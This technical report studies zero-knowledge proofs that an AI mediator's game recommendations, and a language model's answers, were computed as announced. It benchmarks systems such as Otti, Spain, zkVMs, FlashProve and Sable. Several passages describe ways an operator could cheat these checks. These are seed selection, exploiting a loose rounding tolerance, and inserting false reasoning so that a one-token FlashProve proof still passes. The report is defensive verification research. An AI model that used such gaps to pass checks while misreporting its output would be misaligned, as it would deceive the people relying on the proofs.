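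*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows a weakness in proofs that a developer trained a small machine-learning model correctly. A dishonest developer could train the model with many random seeds, keep the version it preferred and give a valid proof of that run. With 1,000 seeds, the researchers could push up to 13.4% of the model's confident predictions towards the opposite answer.

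They proposed proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, regardless of which run produced it. This made the computation to be proved up to 246 times smaller, measured in yes-or-no logic operations. The method works because the models they tested each have a single best solution. A tie-breaking rule would give a mediator a single best solution too. So for most games, proving the answer, with a well-chosen tie-breaking rule, seems better than proving the solver's run.

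### Rounding and approximate equilibria

The certificate requires two numbers to be equal, but computers usually round. For example, three probabilities of 1/3 do not add up to exactly 1 when written as rounded decimals. Otti therefore accepts two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance, which its user can set.

An operator could exploit a loose tolerance. Suppose the checker for Yield/Dare accepts any total payoff within 0.01 of the ceiling. The operator could occasionally replace the proper draw with "Player 1 dares, Player 2 yields". Its client, Player 1, would gain about 0.012 points per round, and Player 2 would lose about 0.022 (own calculation). With a tolerance of one part in a billion, the gain would be negligible. The announced rule should therefore state the tolerance.

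Slack in the obedience constraints matters too. If the checker lets every constraint fall short of zero by up to ε, the ceiling on the total payoff rises by 1.5ε, because the constraints' multipliers in Yield/Dare add up to 1.5.

The operator can avoid rounding in small games. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) notes that if all payoffs are fractions, the corner points of the set of correlated equilibria are fractions too. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner, so the operator can multiply everything by a common denominator and work in whole numbers. For Yield/Dare, that denominator is 4. The distribution becomes (2, 1, 1, 0), each "told to yield" multiplier becomes 3, and the ceiling becomes 42. The total payoff is 12 × 2 + 9 + 9 = 42, which exactly equals the ceiling.

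In larger games, the whole numbers can become too long to be practical. A good alternative is Tan and colleagues' method, which carries an upper and a lower limit for every number through the calculation, so rounding can make the proven claim weaker but never false. A mediator could use this to prove, for example, that nobody gains more than 0.001 by disobeying.

Two distributions can be close in value but far apart. In the format game, they can have identical totals and affect Player 2 completely differently. With the Gini measure as the tie-break, however, a nearly optimal score guarantees a nearly correct distribution. If the score is within 0.0001 of the maximum, the distribution is at most 0.01 from the correct one in straight-line distance (own calculation).

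### Coarse correlated equilibrium and learning algorithms

A coarse correlated equilibrium needs only one constraint for each player and each fixed action. For Player 1 and a fixed action a′, it is

Σ over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

With ten actions, each player has 10 of these constraints instead of 90 obedience constraints. They are still linear, so the best coarse correlated equilibrium is also the solution of a linear program, and the same kind of certificate proves it. In Yield/Dare the two conditions are identical, because a player with two actions has only one way to disobey each instruction. In larger games, a player might benefit on average from following the mediator but still want to disobey a particular recommendation, so agents who choose their actions after hearing the recommendation should ask for the stronger obedience condition.

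Operators might prefer the coarse version because simple learning algorithms can find it. Merten and colleagues verified one such algorithm, multiplicative weights, in which each simulated player keeps a weight for every action and lowers the weights of actions that do badly. After the players repeat the game many times, the record of their moves comes to resemble a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator could then draw a recommendation from that record.

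If the rule requires only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, the proof is simple. The checker counts how often each pair of actions occurred and tests whether the constraints hold within the stated tolerance. It needs no multipliers because the solution doesn't have to be optimal.

But this rule leaves the operator a lot of choice. In the format game, simulated players who start with a preference for A will usually settle on A, so the operator could decide the outcome by setting the starting weights. To prevent this, the rule would have to fix the starting weights, the learning rate and the number of rounds, and the operator would have to prove that it ran the algorithm with those settings. That should be easier than proving a run of simplex, since the loop has a known length and the algorithm uses its weights in a fixed order. The proof would still grow with every round of learning.

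### When the agents can check for themselves

If every agent knows all the payoffs, nobody needs cryptography to check the solver. The operator can publish the distribution and the multipliers, and each agent can test the three conditions on its own computer. For Yield/Dare, this takes about twenty multiplications. Checking is also easier than solving in general. Goemans and colleagues estimate that the work for a program with d variables and constraints grows roughly as d² for checking and d^2.37 for the fastest known method of solving. In a small game, an agent could solve the program again.

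Dolev, Panagopoulou and colleagues designed a system around this idea in *Rationality authority for provable rational behavior*. The inventor of a game, who may be biased, recommends an equilibrium and supplies a proof that it is feasible and optimal. The players follow the advice only after standard checking software has verified the proof.

In the hybrid design, the agents may well see the whole table when they approve the language model's draft of a game. If they do, a published certificate is enough for them to check the distribution. Only the random draw has to stay private until both agents have moved. If they don't mind learning each other's instructions afterwards, the operator can commit to the draw before the round and reveal it at the end. Each agent can then recompute the recommendations, but it will discover any cheating only after it has acted.

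The agents need a zero-knowledge proof if they want to keep their payoffs from each other, because publishing the certificate would reveal too much about them. Player 1 could use the distribution (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) and the positive multiplier on Player 2's "told to yield" constraint to work out that Player 2 loses exactly twice as much by daring at the wrong moment as he gains by daring at the right one (own calculation). This would be useful to Player 1 in their next negotiation.

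Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* of the same danger in proofs about secret software, where a public certificate can in the extreme case reveal the whole system. One of their methods hides the multipliers and proves only that valid ones exist. A mediator with private payoffs should do the same and also hide the distribution.

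## How fast can a compact algorithm be proved, and for how large a game?

An operator could probably prove the best equilibrium for two players with 30 actions each in one to ten seconds. This estimate comes from proofs of other linear programs of similar size, since there seem to be no published timings for equilibrium certificates.

### Measured times for linear programs

Angel and colleagues tested Otti, their compiler for optimality certificates, on 28 linear programs from a standard benchmark for solvers. The programs resemble real problems in resource allocation, finance and government. The tests used the Spartan proof system and ran on a server with 40 processors and 200 GB of memory.

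The linear programs took between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds to prove. The study also included semidefinite programs and the training of simple classifiers, and proving times across all the problems ranged from 100 milliseconds to 19 seconds. Every linear-program proof was smaller than 100 KB and took less than a second to verify. On average, solving and proving a linear program took about 40 times as long as just solving it.

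These results date from 2022. In 2026, DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, in *Spain*, reran Otti on five of the programs and compared it with their own proof system, also called Spain. They used a single processor core for both. The smallest and largest of the five were:

| Program | Variables | Arithmetic constraints in Otti | Proof size in Otti | Proving time, Otti | Proving time, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
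| afiro | 32 | 36,811 | 20 KB | 0.27 s | 0.033 s |
| scsd8 | 2,750 | 3.6 million | 81 KB | 9.9 s | 0.32 s |

Spain is faster because it accepts an equation if the two sides differ by less than a small tolerance, so most operations need only one or a few constraints instead of one for every binary digit. For scsd8, it needs 5,900 constraints instead of millions.

A mediator with private payoffs can't use Spain yet, because Spain's proofs are not zero-knowledge. The prover and verifier also have to exchange messages during the proof, so the operator could not simply attach a finished proof to a recommendation. If the payoffs are public, the agents can check the certificate themselves and have little need for Spain.

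Verification times depend on the agent's hardware. DeStefano and colleagues needed 8.9 seconds to verify Otti's proof for scsd8 on one core of a slower machine, almost as long as it took to produce the proof. Spain's proof took 0.03 seconds to verify.

Newer systems closer to Otti's are also faster. PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, reports that Spartan2, a successor to Spartan, proved a SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes in 523 milliseconds. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and proving this one takes nearly a million arithmetic constraints (own estimate). That is nearly two million constraints a second, compared with about 350,000 for Otti on scsd8, though the comparison is rough because the hardware and settings differ. Another system, Binius, proved the same hash in 103 milliseconds but needed about five seconds on a phone.

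### How the proof grows with the game

If each company in the network example could choose from 30 speeds instead of two, the mediator's linear program would have 30 × 30 = 900 probabilities and 2 × 30 × 29 = 1,740 obedience constraints.

With n players and m actions each, there are mⁿ probabilities and n × m × (m − 1) obedience constraints. The last column of this table gives this report's own estimates, which extend the earlier count for Yield/Dare on the same assumptions.

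| Players | Actions each | Probabilities | Obedience constraints | Arithmetic constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 550 |
| 2 | 30 | 900 | 1,740 | 280,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 19,800 | 5.9 million |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 20 | 90,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 110 million |

In the single-core tests, Otti took 0.9 seconds to prove a linear program with 229,000 arithmetic constraints. At that rate, the game with 30 speeds would take about a second, and the ten-player game about a third of a second (own estimates).

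These estimates assume a checker written specifically for games. Otti's general-purpose compiler would produce many more constraints. The 30-speed game has 2,640 variables and conditions in total, compared with 3,148 for scsd8, so ten seconds is a reasonable guess for Otti. It could take longer, because each obedience constraint in this game involves 30 probabilities, and Angel and colleagues found that the complexity of each condition affects the size of the proof. For example, the program israel needed 511,156 arithmetic constraints, more than twice as many as sc205, even though sc205 has more variables and equations.

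Memory could become a problem before time does. On the 200 GB server, Otti proved a classifier problem with 6.8 million arithmetic constraints but ran out of memory at 9.4 million. The game with two players and 100 actions would therefore be close to that limit, and the one with 20 players far beyond it. DeStefano and colleagues put the practical limit for one machine at about 540 million constraints, unless it has terabytes of memory and hundreds of cores. So a large enough server might prove the 20-player game in five or six minutes at Otti's single-core rate (own estimate).

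However, that game also has 21 million payoffs, and the agents would have to approve all of them before the round. As games grow, listing every payoff will probably become impractical sooner than proving the solution will.

Symmetry can shrink the linear program for a large game. If the 20 companies are interchangeable, only the number that dare matters, so the mediator can draw that number at random and then pick which companies dare, giving each the same chance. The linear program then has 21 probabilities, one for each possible number, and two obedience constraints, and it still finds the largest possible total payoff (own calculation).

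The estimates don't include proving that the checker used the committed payoffs. One way to prove this is to hash the payoffs inside the proof. The 30-speed game has 1,800 payoffs, or 7,200 bytes at four bytes each. At the speed PSE reports for Spartan2, proving their SHA-256 hash would take nearly two seconds, perhaps longer than proving the equilibrium (own estimate). Poseidon, a hash function designed for proof systems, is a better choice. One system PSE tested needed about a thousandth as much memory for Poseidon as for SHA-256.

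### Proving a solver's run in a virtual machine

If the announced rule names a particular solver, the operator has to prove it ran that solver. The simplest tool is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves the execution of ordinary compiled programs. *SoK* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, divides each one into three layers. The first defines the instructions a program can use, the second records what happens as the program runs, and the third turns that record into a proof.

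*Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) measured two popular zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1, on 58 programs, many of them numerical, using a consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090. Without compiler optimisation, the median proving time was 3.83 seconds for RISC Zero and 1.90 seconds for SP1, and RISC Zero's slowest proof took 2,071 seconds. Standard optimisation settings cut proving times by about half. The researchers had reduced the inputs to several programs to make proofs feasible.

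Proving is much slower on ordinary processors. In July 2025, Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* compared six systems on a 48-processor server. To prove 32,768 steps of the Fibonacci sequence, a simple series of additions, Jolt took 3.2 seconds, SP1 took 15.0 and RISC Zero took 17.1. Starknet's developers built two of the six systems, but neither was the fastest.

Newer zkVMs are faster on a single H100, a data-centre graphics card. *ZKsync Airbender zkVM* (2026), an article by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, lists 21.8 million processor cycles a second for Airbender, 3.45 million for SP1 Turbo and 1.1 million for RISC Zero. A cycle is roughly one simple instruction.

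A solver takes many cycles to run. For the 30-speed game, the textbook version of simplex keeps a table of about 1.6 million numbers and updates all of them at every step. zkVMs have no built-in decimal arithmetic, so the program has to imitate it with whole numbers. If each update takes 100 cycles and the solver takes 500 steps, the run takes about 80 billion cycles. Proving it would take about an hour at the speed listed for Airbender and more than six hours at SP1 Turbo's (own estimates). A more efficient version of simplex would still be much slower to prove than a certificate.

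The operator can instead run the certificate checker inside the zkVM. For the 30-speed game, the checker does about 100,000 multiplications, which it can do in whole numbers. At 20 cycles each, that makes about two million cycles, or less than a second at either proving speed. Fixed overhead might add about half a second, judging by RISC Zero's fastest proof in the tests by Gassmann and colleagues. This looks like the easiest way to build a first version of the hybrid, since a programmer could write the checker in an ordinary language.

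However, zkVMs need more memory and produce larger proofs than the other proof systems compared in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* (Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak, 2026). Hulek et al. also point out that privacy depends on the system and how it is used, so an operator can't assume that a "zero-knowledge" virtual machine hides the payoffs. The compiler matters too, because a zkVM proves what the compiled program did. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, found that 48 of 88 known compiler bugs could make a program on SP1 produce a wrong output.

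An operator can also combine a zkVM with a purpose-built checker, as *ZK-ProVer* (Ke, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does for software verification. Its zkVM proves that a program was translated correctly into a logical formula, and a separate set of constraints checks a certificate about the formula. For a mediator, the zkVM could turn a short description of a game into a linear program, and a purpose-built checker could check the certificate. This would suit the game with 20 interchangeable companies, which has a short description despite its huge full table.

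### Small neural networks as the rule

The compact algorithm could also be a small neural network. It would take the payoffs as input and output a probability for each joint action. The operator would commit to the network's weights in advance and prove that the probabilities came from that network.

In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) tested six proof systems on simple networks of increasing size and depth. They concluded that practical applications would need a prover built for the purpose. The paper appeared in a cryptography archive in May 2026, but the company Modulus Labs first published it in January 2023, so it doesn't describe current systems.

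*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article by noze that collects published results, lists a more recent proving time of 2.2 seconds per image, on one processor core, for an image-recognition network with 15.2 million parameters. A network for the 30-speed game with one hidden layer of 1,000 units would need only about 2.7 million weights to turn 1,800 payoffs into 900 probabilities, so proving it should take a couple of seconds or less (own estimate).

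But proving that the network ran correctly does not prove that its answer is an equilibrium. In Yield/Dare, a network might give probabilities of 0.49 to both players yielding, 0.26 to only Player 2 daring and 0.25 to only Player 1 daring. Neither player would gain by disobeying these recommendations, but the total payoff is 10.47 instead of 10.5. If the network instead gave 0.51 to both players yielding and split the rest evenly between the other two outcomes, a player told to yield would do better to dare.

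The operator can check the obedience constraints in the same proof and use a conventional solver if the network's answer violates them. For small games, the operator could instead use the solver from the start to get the best equilibrium and its certificate. A network makes more sense for games too large to solve exactly.

### Games with several stages

So far, each player has moved once. Now suppose the companies share the link all day, and each gradually learns how urgent its own data is. The mediator's advice at noon can depend on what happened in the morning. Game theorists represent such a game as a tree, in which each node is a situation that could arise and each branch is a move or a chance event.

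These trees grow quickly. Ten rounds of Yield/Dare, treated as a single game, have 4¹⁰ possible endings, or about a million. Finding the best equilibrium is also NP-hard for the common forms of correlated equilibrium in multi-stage games. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the tree, and most researchers believe none exists.

*Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) shows that the difficulty comes from the mediator's memory. In the usual forms of correlated equilibrium, the mediator remembers only its exchange with the player it is currently advising. It therefore has to give the same advice in situations it can't tell apart, and no small set of linear conditions describes all its possible strategies.

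If the mediator can receive messages from every player and remember them all, the best equilibrium is again the solution of a linear program. In the network example, each company would report how urgent its data is, and the mediator would use both reports when advising either company. The program's conditions must ensure that a company gains nothing by lying in its report or by disobeying the advice.

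The size of this program is at most proportional to the number of players times the number of nodes times the number of sequences. A sequence is everything one player has observed and done up to some point. The program is much smaller if players can stay silent but can't lie, for example because each company must support its report with signed records from its equipment. Its size is then roughly the number of nodes times the largest number of moves at any node times the number of stages.

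In practice, solving time can depend heavily on the type of equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues timed solvers on 23 multi-stage games but did not prove the results. In a ride-sharing game with 6,274 nodes, linear programming failed to find the best correlated equilibrium within an hour under any of three common definitions. With a mediator that remembered messages, linear programming took 6 minutes 25 seconds when players could lie, and less than a second when they could only provide verifiable information or stay silent.

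NP-hardness describes the worst case, and some hard games are manageable. In the same ride-sharing game, the researchers' learning algorithm took between 15 and 23 seconds to find correlated equilibria that fell short of the best by at most 1% of the payoff range. But the operator might not be able to prove that such an equilibrium is nearly optimal, because theorists don't expect every instance of an NP-hard problem to have a short certificate of optimality. The operator could still prove obedience alone, but it could then choose whichever equilibrium it preferred.

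A hybrid mediator for multi-stage games should therefore remember what every player tells it. The kind of certificate used for Yield/Dare then works here too, although the proof may be large. For example, a game in which players can't lie might have a tree with 10,000 nodes, ten stages and at most four moves at each node. Its linear program could have up to 400,000 probabilities, which would mean tens of millions of arithmetic constraints and a proving time of a minute or more (own estimate).

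### Games without a list of actions

A linear program needs a finite list of actions, but a company, for example, may be able to send data at any speed up to the link's capacity. The mediator can handle this by allowing only certain speeds, such as 30 evenly spaced ones. The proof shows that no player gains by switching to another speed on the list, but a player might still gain a little by choosing one in between. With 100 speeds, this gain would usually be smaller, but the proof would need about 20 times as many arithmetic constraints.

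When even a rough list makes the game too large to solve exactly, neural networks can search for an approximate equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a four-round auction in which each bidder could value an item at one of six levels. Their system trained networks to search for profitable deviations and used the results to improve the auction's rules. It reached an expected revenue of about 1.1, more than any standard second-price auction could earn. But the researchers warn that the figures might not be exact, because a trained network can miss the best deviation. An operator could therefore prove that it followed the resulting rules, but could not rule out that a bidder would gain by deviating.

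Written proposals are harder still, because small changes in wording can matter and there is no obvious way to space the proposals evenly. A language model would have to supply a short list, as with the "send overnight" option in the network example. The certificate would cover only the proposals on that list, so it would be valid even if the list left out a better compromise.

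## How long does it take to prove a language model's whole answer?

With the fastest systems of November 2026, proving an answer from a large language model takes roughly one to seven minutes on a single graphics card. The time depends mainly on the model's size and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt and the answer.

The operator first replaces the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers, and publishes a commitment to its weights. After each answer, the operator proves the matrix multiplications with the sumcheck protocol and most of the other steps with lookup tables.

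### Why the model has to use whole numbers

Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

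Graphics cards add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many requests they process at once. This can change a token, and Solberg points out that a single changed token changes every later one. The same prompt can therefore have several legitimate answers, but a proof requires exactly one. A proof could imitate floating-point arithmetic step by step, but Yoon, Zhang and Liao found in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) that this could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

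Solberg's system, Sable, stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127, with a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47. Fixed rules determine how Sable rounds numbers and breaks ties, so the same prompt and random seed always give the same answer.

The whole-number version is slightly worse than the original. Solberg tested it on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32.5-billion-parameter model. The two versions ranked the same next token first at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The score fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on a set of school maths problems. FlashProve, Anthropic's system, also uses a whole-number version, which differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

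More precision would help, but it can add considerably to the proving time. When Solberg used 12 binary digits instead of 8 for the numbers that the model compares in its attention steps, the gap in how well the two versions predict text shrank by 37%. He estimates that this change would add 30% to the proving time at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384. Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that the numbers passing through a model need more precision than its weights do. They also found that removing digits often saves less proving time than one would expect.

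Song's more basic objection is that providers do not serve these whole-number models. If an operator serves the ordinary model and proves the whole-number one, their outputs will sometimes differ, and an honest operator will then have no valid proof to give. Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, leaves the floating-point model unchanged and proves random samples of its computation. This took 450 seconds of graphics-card time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so it is not yet faster.

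An operator can avoid the disagreement by serving the whole-number model itself. Solberg built software that does this. When handling 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version of the model, but took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. That seems acceptable for a mediator, because the operator can announce from the start that it serves the whole-number model.

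### Proving a matrix product with sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose that matrix A holds the numbers coming out of one layer and matrix B holds the next layer's weights. A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover says that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier can check this without redoing the multiplication:

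1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2. It mixes the rows of C with weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, which gives (91, 106). It then mixes those two numbers with weights 1 − 2 = −1 and 2, which gives 121.
2. Mixing the rows of A with the first pair of weights gives (7, 8), and mixing the columns of B with the second pair gives (7, 9). If C is correct, 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 must equal 121.
3. The prover sends the formula g(x) = (7 + x)(7 + 2x) = 49 + 21x + 2x². Its value at 0 is the first product, 49, and its value at 1 is the second, 72. The verifier checks that they add up to 121.
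4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 204. The prover now has to show that the two brackets at x = 5 really are 12 and 17, which multiply to 204.

The 12 is a mixture of all four entries of A, and the 17 of all four entries of B. The commitment to the weights lets the prover reveal the 17 and prove that it is correct without sending B. The claim about the 12 becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, and the prover works backwards through the model this way until it reaches the prompt.

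If the prover had changed the 50 in C to 51, the mixture in step 1 would be 127, and the prover would need a different formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 127. Two different quadratic formulas agree at most at two points. Sable draws the random number from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so the false formula would almost certainly fail in step 4.

Each round of steps 3 and 4 halves the number of products left to check, so larger matrices need more rounds. The layers of Qwen2.5-32B are 5,120 numbers wide, and a sum of that length takes 13 rounds (own calculation). In practice, the random numbers come from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, so the operator can produce the whole proof alone and attach it to a message.

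Sumcheck suits language models because it adds little work to a large matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, but the extra work of proving the result grows only as n².

### Proving the other steps with lookup tables

Other steps involve functions such as exponentials and square roots, which a proof system cannot calculate directly. The prover instead looks up the answers in a fixed table. This small table gives 1,000 × e⁻ˣ, rounded to whole numbers:

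| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table value | 1,000 | 368 | 135 | 50 |

Suppose the model needs the value for 1 twice and the value for 3 once. The prover commits to the pairs it used, which are (1, 368), (1, 368) and (3, 50). It also commits to the number of times it used each column of the table: 0, 2, 0 and 1. The proof system then uses a random multiplier to turn each pair into a single number. If (1, 368) becomes c and (3, 50) becomes d, the two sides of this equation must match at a random number Z:

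1/(Z − c) + 1/(Z − c) + 1/(Z − d) = 2/(Z − c) + 1/(Z − d)

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each entry in the table, multiplied by that entry's count. A false pair such as (1, 400) would add a fraction to the left side that no choice of counts could balance. The prover uses more sumchecks to show that it added both sides correctly.

Sable also uses tables to check its rounding, which adds more lookups. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B contains 108 billion lookups, or about 26 million per token (own calculation). Solberg attributes almost all of the proving time to lookups, commitments and the remaining constraints. This helps explain why the proof takes so much longer than running the model, even though the matrix products take little time to prove.

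The tables can also make the model less accurate. Yoon and colleagues found that the tables sometimes reduce accuracy more than rounding the weights does, especially the table for the step that divides by a square root to keep numbers in a normal range. Making only that table more precise restored most of the lost accuracy.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's inference on 2,048 tokens, according to Solberg's comparison. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported proving GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Solberg gives the time as 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. Qu and colleagues also measured a 185-fold speed-up over ZKML, a general system for proving machine-learning models.

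Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepProve* that neither system proved a complete answer, because zkGPT covered a single token and zkLLM covered only parts of the computation. Their system, DeepProve, proves every token the model generates. It proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google, and verification took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

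Once the model has generated its answer, DeepProve's prover can process the prompt and the answer together instead of proving the run one token at a time. It shows that each token follows from the ones before it. FlashProve and Sable use the same shortcut.

The layers can also be proved separately. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) makes a small proof for each part of each layer and links the proofs into a chain, so that many machines can work on them at once. For a 12-layer model, the proofs total only about 83 KB. Wang measured complete layers only at sizes much smaller than GPT-2's. For GPT-2, Wang projects that a proof would take about 14 minutes with one graphics card or two minutes with 12, and does not intend the system for real-time conversation.

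According to noze, a start-up called Attestable announced proofs for up to about 16,000 tokens in August 2026 and described its benchmarks as early results from a single H100. The same article gives a figure of 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters on one processor core, but the preprint it cites for this figure does not describe the experimental setup.

### FlashProve

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, which contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so FlashProve has to prove only the roughly 17 billion parameters that a token uses. FlashProve loads the weights in pieces from main memory, so one H100 GPU with 80 GB is enough, though the machine needs about 290 GB of main memory.

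The commitment to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and the operator can then use it for around 16 million requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the prover proves about 111 tokens a second when it works on 24 requests together, each with a window of 1,024 tokens. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one earlier system had proved this model, and it needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's rate is about 5,700 times higher (own calculation), although the two systems may have run on different hardware.

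Each proof is 18.8 MB. Verifying one takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on a single thread, and doesn't require a graphics card. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes how the team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the software match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

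These timings may cover only part of an answer because, as Solberg points out, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability given everything else in the window. That would be enough for a mediator that answers "yield" immediately. But if the model reasons first, the operator could insert false reasoning such as "Player 1 should dare". The model's most likely next token could then be "dare", and the proof would pass.

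Proving each token of a 500-token answer separately would take the operator about 77 minutes at the batch rate (own calculation). FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token in a single proof, but the test for each token is looser because the token doesn't have to be the model's first choice.

### Sable

Sable checks every token, the random choices between tokens and where the answer stops. Solberg ran it on one RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card with 96 GB of memory. For Qwen2.5-32B, proving took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384. At a public rental price of $2.50 an hour for the card, these proofs cost 6.4 cents and 28 cents.

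| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | 32.5 billion parameters |
| Longest input tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB at 4,096 tokens, 345.7 MiB at 16,384 |
| Verification on one processor core | 21 s | 19 s at 4,096 tokens, 40 s at 16,384 |
| Tokens checked by default | One | All |
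| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Solberg also tested Sable on a mixture of experts with 30.5 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3.3 billion. Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, compared with 121.8 seconds for a similar model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters for each token. The proof took about 70% as long even though each token uses only about a tenth as many parameters, partly because the prover still has to process the commitment to all the weights. On mixtures of experts, Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve for each parameter that a token uses.

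Solberg hopes to shrink Sable's proofs by having a second proof show that a verifier would accept the first. He estimates that the first stage would add about 10% to the proving time, but he has built only part of it. The final version would also be zero-knowledge.

For now, Sable doesn't suit a mediator that gives private recommendations, because its verifier needs the full text of the answer, including both players' instructions. FlashProve can hide the weights, but that alone doesn't solve the problem, because the mediator has to hide part of the text.

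### Throughput and waiting time

FlashProve takes about 59 seconds to prove a single window of 1,024 tokens. It can prove 24 windows at once in about 221 seconds, which is 111 tokens a second, or about nine seconds a window. The graphics card works less efficiently on a single window.

| Work done together | Tokens per second | Time until the proofs are ready |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, 1 window of 1,024 tokens | 17.4 | 59 s |
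| FlashProve, 24 windows | 111 | 221 s |
| FlashProve, 64 windows | 123 | 531 s |
| Sable, 1 text of 4,096 tokens | 44 | 92.5 s |
| Sable, 4 texts of 4,096 tokens | 65 | 253 s |
| Sable, 1 text of 16,384 tokens | 41 | 398 s |

The FlashProve waiting times and the Sable rates are this report's calculations from the published figures. Razzaq notes that batches of 64 are unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory.

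Large batches suit an operator that wants to prove many answers with less graphics-card time and can deliver the proofs later. A mediator whose agents are waiting to move should prove each recommendation alone, even though this uses about six times as much graphics-card time per token. With FlashProve, the agents would have a verified proof after about 76 to 80 seconds, not counting the time to generate the answer and send the proof (own calculation). With Sable and 4,096 tokens, they would have one after about 111 seconds. Downloading the proof at 100 megabits a second would add about 1.5 seconds for FlashProve and 11 for Sable.

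Splitting a proof across several graphics cards could shorten the wait. DeepProve's results with several machines suggest this is possible, but the published figures for FlashProve and Sable are for a single card.

### What long reasoning costs

Many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A mediator might write 16,000 tokens about Yield/Dare and then give each player a one-word recommendation. A proof that covers the reasoning would take Sable almost seven minutes and cost about 28 cents.

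Proving time eventually grows faster than the length of the text. In the attention steps, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text four times as long needs about 16 times as many comparisons. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds to prove one text with the same total length. If this pattern continues, a text of 32,768 tokens would take about 19 minutes and one of 65,536 tokens just over an hour (own estimates). Solberg's graphics card ran out of memory at around 32,000 tokens, so these proofs would need different hardware or a prover that uses less memory.

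Larger models also take longer to prove. FlashProve needs about 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter the model uses. At that rate, a proof for 16,384 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 15 minutes, not counting the extra time for attention (own estimate). FlashProve cannot currently produce such a proof because it is limited to 1,024 tokens.

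An operator could save time by limiting how long the mediator reasons, though its recommendations might get worse. In the hybrid, the model can reason at any length while it formalises the game, because none of those tokens go into the proof.

### How much slower is proving than running the model?

Proving takes between 17 and 94 times as long as running the model, depending largely on what the researchers compare it with.

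| What the system proved | Compared with | Proving takes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens (Sable) | Solberg's own whole-number software | 50 times as long |
| The same | A faster 8-bit version | About 90 times as long |
| A mixture of experts, 4,096 tokens (Sable) | Solberg's own software | 17 times as long |
| The same | The time to read the prompt only | 41 times as long |
| Llama 4 Maverick (FlashProve) | Ordinary serving on eight H100s | 72 times the graphics-card time |
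| The same | Ordinary serving at the heaviest load | 94 times the graphics-card time |

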